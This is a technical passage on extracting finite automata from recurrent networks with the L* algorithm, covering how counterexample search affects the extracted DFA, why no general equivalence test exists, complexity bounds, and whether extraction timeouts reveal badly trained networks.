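| every n | 32 | No DFA exists | Accept |
| n up to 20 | 32 | 42 | Reject |
| n up to 1,000,000 | 32 | 2,000,002 | Accept |

No string in the table at this point starts with more than 17 a's. The networks differ only on strings that start with at least 21 a's, so they have given the same answer to every query, and the three runs are identical.

A larger budget would separate the network capped at 20 from the other two, because its run can end with the correct 42-state DFA. Separating the other two this way is impractical. By the time the hypothesis reached n = 1,000,000, the table would have about 2 × 10¹⁸ cells, and filling it at a billion cells per second would take more than 60 years. A single membership query on the string of 1,000,001 a's followed by 1,000,001 b's would separate them, but one would only know to try that string if one already suspected where the cap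 was.

No finite number of membership queries can prove that a network's language is regular or that it is non-regular. The strings that the network has accepted so far form a finite set, which is a regular language that fits all the answers. Adding aⁿbⁿ to this set for every n too large to have appeared in a query gives a non-regular language that fits them equally well.

The size of an exact DFA is almost as uncertain. The run gives a lower bound of 32 states. The network's finite precision gives an upper bound, which is 2³²⁰⁰ states for the GRU with 100 hidden values discussed earlier.

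The run also provides little evidence of how closely a small DFA could match the network on most strings. There are 2,097,151 strings of a's and b's with up to 20 symbols, and each of the three networks accepts 11 of them. A one-state DFA that rejects everything therefore agrees with each network on all but 11. The email network is a less trivial example. A DFA for the address format it was trained on needs only 13 states and agrees with the network on all 40,000 training strings, whereas the 134-state hypothesis was close to random on them.

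### How the search changes the result

The number of states also depends on how the teacher looks for counterexamples. Weiss and colleagues showed this with a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units, trained to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z. The training set had about 44,600 strings, about 60 per cent of them balanced, with nesting up to 11 deep. The unbalanced strings were random sequences and altered copies of balanced ones. Both networks classified the whole training set correctly.

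Weiss and colleagues extracted a DFA from each network twice, once with the abstraction and once with uniform random sampling, allowing 400 seconds per run. Depth in the table is the deepest nesting that any hypothesis handled while it still behaved like balanced parentheses.

| Network | Search | Counterexamples | Depth | Agreement with network on training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Abstraction | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
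| GRU | Random | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Abstraction | 9 | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random | 3 | 3 | 94.19% |

With the abstraction, the counterexamples in both runs were )), then (()), ((())) and so on, one level deeper each time. Finding them all took about 51 seconds for the GRU and 47 for the LSTM. The random sampler found )) within two seconds in both runs. For the GRU, its second counterexample, (()i)ma, took 33 seconds, and it found no third. For the LSTM, it took 58 seconds to find tg(gu()uh) and another 232 to find a 24-symbol string with three levels of nesting.

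A DFA needs d + 2 states to track nesting up to depth d, so the LSTM run with the abstraction shows that an exact DFA needs at least ten states. The run with random sampling shows only that it needs at least five, because its search was worse. The random runs also make the LSTM look more capable than the GRU, although the abstraction reached the same depth on both. A small automaton from a cut-off run is therefore no evidence that the network is simple.

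A DFA that accepted every string would agree with either network on about 60 per cent of the training set, so 87 per cent agreement is less impressive than it looks. On about 44,600 strings, 99.98 per cent agreement means roughly nine disagreements, and 87.12 per cent means more than 5,700.

The abstraction also found an error in the GRU. Its second-to-last counterexample is a run of opening parentheses, the letter v, an innermost pair and a run of closing parentheses. The string is unbalanced because the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ, but the GRU accepts it. After this counterexample, the hypotheses no longer matched balanced parentheses up to any depth. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the GRU had overfitted to peculiarities of its training data. That data included deeper nesting than this string has, so unfamiliar depth does not explain the error. The random sampler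 found no such string.

### What a finished run proves

A run that ends with an accepted hypothesis proves just as little about regularity. Weiss and colleagues ran their method without its two safeguards, the fine initial division of the hidden space and the random strings, and the results show how wrong an accepted hypothesis can be. All the networks in the table below learned from random DFAs and had test accuracies that round to 100 per cent. Each row averages ten networks, and agreement is measured on random strings of 1,000 symbols.

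| Network, units per layer | States in target | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 100 | 5 | 5.0 states in 4.1 s, agreement 1.00 | 2.1 states in 0.2 s, agreement 0.64 |
| LSTM, 500 | 10 | 10.0 states in 16.3 s, agreement 1.00 | 1.7 states in 0.2 s, agreement 0.55 |
| GRU, 100 | 10 | 23.3 states in 13.9 s, agreement 1.00 | 1.7 states in 0.2 s, agreement 0.55 |
| GRU, 500 | 10 | 10.0 states in 12.0 s, agreement 1.00 | 2.5 states in 0.3 s, agreement 0.59 |

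In 11 of the 18 settings that Weiss and colleagues tested, the teacher accepted L*'s first hypothesis in all ten runs. The hypothesis and the abstraction agree at that stage because both reflect only how the network classifies very short strings.

Even with the safeguards, a run on a non-regular language can end because the search for counterexamples is weak, as happened with Zuurmond's palindrome network. To establish that the network's language is regular, the teacher would have to show that the hypothesis is correct on every string. Weiss and colleagues suggest such a guarantee as a direction for future work.

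### Why no general equivalence test exists

No algorithm can provide this guarantee for all recurrent networks if their precision is unlimited. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves a result of this kind for networks that give each string a weight instead of a yes or no. Whether such a network gives every string the same weight as a given probabilistic automaton is undecidable, so no program can answer this question correctly in every case.

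Their networks have one hidden layer, rational numbers of unlimited precision, and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. The weights of all strings need not add up to 1. The proof uses Turing's result that no program can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine ever halts:

1. Take any Turing machine and its input. Build a network over the one-letter alphabet {a} that simulates one step of the machine for each a it reads. This is possible by the construction of Siegelmann and Sontag.
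2. Reserve one hidden unit that stays at 0 until the machine halts and then changes to 1.
3. Set the output so that, while this unit is 0, the network gives probability one half to another a and one half to the end of the string. The string aⁿ then has weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.
4. Compare the network with a one-state automaton that gives every aⁿ exactly this weight. If the machine never halts, the two always agree. If it halts, the reserved unit changes the network's output and they differ.

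A program that could decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether the machine halts. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) uses the same idea to prove that the equivalence of two recurrent networks is undecidable. By contrast, a program can test two deterministic weighted automata for equivalence in time that grows with the cube of their total number of states.

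L* deals with networks that accept or reject, so these theorems do not apply to it directly. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether one can decide if a DFA accepts exactly the strings whose weight reaches a given threshold. Another of their results appears to settle this question for their general class of networks. They show that one cannot decide whether a given DFA accepts any string whose weight reaches the threshold. If that DFA accepts every string, the question becomes whether any string reaches the threshold, which is the same as asking whether the network differs from a DFA that rejects every string. They also leave open whether their equivalence result holds for activation functions such as tanh.

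*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a state space model, a sequence network whose hidden state follows a linear recurrence, accepts at least one string. The proof starts from a Minsky machine, a simple program with two counters, for which halting is also undecidable. It constructs a model that reads a string as a proposed record of the program's steps and accepts it only if it is a valid run that ends in the final state. One layer adds or subtracts 1 for each step, much as an LSTM's cell counts. The model accepts some string if and only if the program halts, so an algorithm that could always tell such a model from the one-state DFA that rejects everything would also decide halting.

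Their theorem still holds if precision is limited to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the string's length, which is about the amount of memory a counter needs.

If a network and a DFA differ, a program that tries every string in order of length will eventually find one on which they disagree. If they are equivalent, the program runs forever, and because equivalence is undecidable, no program can confirm it in every case. The structure of a particular network may still allow a proof of equivalence.

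### What remains decidable, and at what cost

Equivalence between a recurrent network and a DFA is decidable when the network has finite precision. As Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) state in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, a recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. A program can therefore run the network and the DFA side by side, record each pair of states they reach together, and stop when no new pairs appear. The two are equivalent if they gave the same answer at every pair.

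A network with two hidden values of 8 bits each has 65,536 possible hidden states, so comparing it with a ten-state DFA involves at most 655,360 pairs, which a program can easily check. For the GRU with 100 values of 32 bits, the limit is ten times 2³²⁰⁰. The program could finish much earlier if the network kept returning to the same hidden states, but trained networks seldom do. Weiss and colleagues' implementation does not allow for two strings leading to exactly the same hidden vector, because they consider the chance too low.

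Limiting the length of the strings also makes the problem decidable, because a program can test them all. But with two symbols, there are about two trillion strings of up to 40 symbols. Faster methods may exist for particular networks, but complexity theory suggests that none works well in general. The table gives the computational complexity that Alsmann and Lange establish for deciding whether a state space model accepts any string. It covers diagonal models, in which the current symbol controls how much of each hidden value carries over to the next step.

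| Restriction | Complexity | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Strings up to a length limit, which counts at its full size as part of the input | NP-complete | Checking a proposed string is fast, but all known methods of finding one can take exponential time |
| The same, with the limit written as a binary number | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | The string itself can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem |
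| Numbers with a constant number of bits, strings of any length | PSPACE-complete | A moderate amount of memory is enough, but known methods can take exponential time |
| The same, with the number of bits given in binary | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE | Known methods may also need exponential memory |

Marzouk and de la Higuera show that comparing their networks with a probabilistic automaton up to a length limit is EXP-hard, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. This result is less severe than it sounds because their proof uses a one-letter alphabet and a limit written in binary. A limit of one million has only 20 binary digits, so testing all million and one strings up to that length counts as exponential in the number of digits. With a limit of 100, there are only 101 strings to test.

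They also consider a weaker question for networks whose weights do form a probability distribution, which is whether the network and the automaton give any string probabilities that differ by more than some amount c. This is decidable for any computable activation function. A program checks strings one at a time until those checked account for at least 1 − c of the probability under both models. The two probabilities of any remaining string can't differ by more than c. If the strings are limited in length, the problem is still NP-hard, even for a network that needs only two bits for each number.

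These worst-case results do not predict how long a comparison takes for a typical trained network, but they explain why extraction methods search for counterexamples and settle for agreement on a sample.

### Does a timeout reveal a badly trained network?

Weiss and colleagues find a practical use for runs that do not finish. They report that whenever a network has failed to generalise properly, their method soon finds several misclassified strings and begins to build very large DFAs. They see the slow growth as a sign that the method easily identifies imperfectly trained networks, including many with perfect accuracy on large test sets.

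Several experiments link timeouts to bad training. None of the extractions from the 40 imperfectly trained networks finished, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The email network had perfect test accuracy, but its extraction exposed real errors and ran out of time. These experiments show only that badly trained networks often cause timeouts. To infer bad training from a timeout, we would also need evidence that extractions from well-trained networks finish.

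Extraction from a network that has correctly learned a non-regular language cannot finish if the teacher keeps finding counterexamples. This seems to be what happened with the aⁿbⁿ network, whose run reached its 400-second limit with hypotheses that were correct up to n = 20. A run can also reach its time limit because the language is regular but has a very large DFA, or because the teacher is slow, as in many of the LSTM runs by Wickramasinghe and colleagues that reached their limit.

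Extraction can also finish on an imperfect network. Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs with 50 units on five-state DFAs over five symbols, and the networks' test accuracy averaged 99 per cent. Extraction took 16.7 seconds on average, under the 30-second limit, so at least some runs finished. The extracted automata averaged almost 20 states, although the correct number was five.

If the intended language is known, the counterexamples are better evidence than the timeout, because one can check whether the network or the hypothesis was wrong on each string. The table gives the results of this check for four extractions by Weiss and colleagues, each limited to 400 seconds. It leaves out strings that they supplied in advance.

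| Network | Counterexamples found | Strings the network misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced parentheses, GRU | 10 | 1 |
| Balanced parentheses, LSTM | 9 | 0 |
| Email addresses, LSTM | 7 | 3 |
| Letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order, LSTM | 14 | 5 |

The LSTM for balanced parentheses shows why the stage at which a run stops also matters. None of its counterexamples is an error, yet the run timed out while L* was repairing the table after the last one. If the network had answered correctly throughout, the next hypothesis would have needed 11 states and a table of roughly 16,000 cells, which takes a few seconds to fill at 5,000 queries per second. Weiss and colleagues blame noise in the network's answers, and the repair supports this explanation because it took much longer than a DFA of that size should need. The timeout alone is not evidence of noise, since even a perfect network for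 this language would eventually have reached the time limit.

If the intended language is not regular, a run that finishes can indicate a worse network than a run that is cut off. Suppose someone trained all three networks from the earlier comparison to accept aⁿbⁿ for every n. The network that stops at n = 20 has learned the language worst, but it is the only one whose extraction would finish in a reasonable time.
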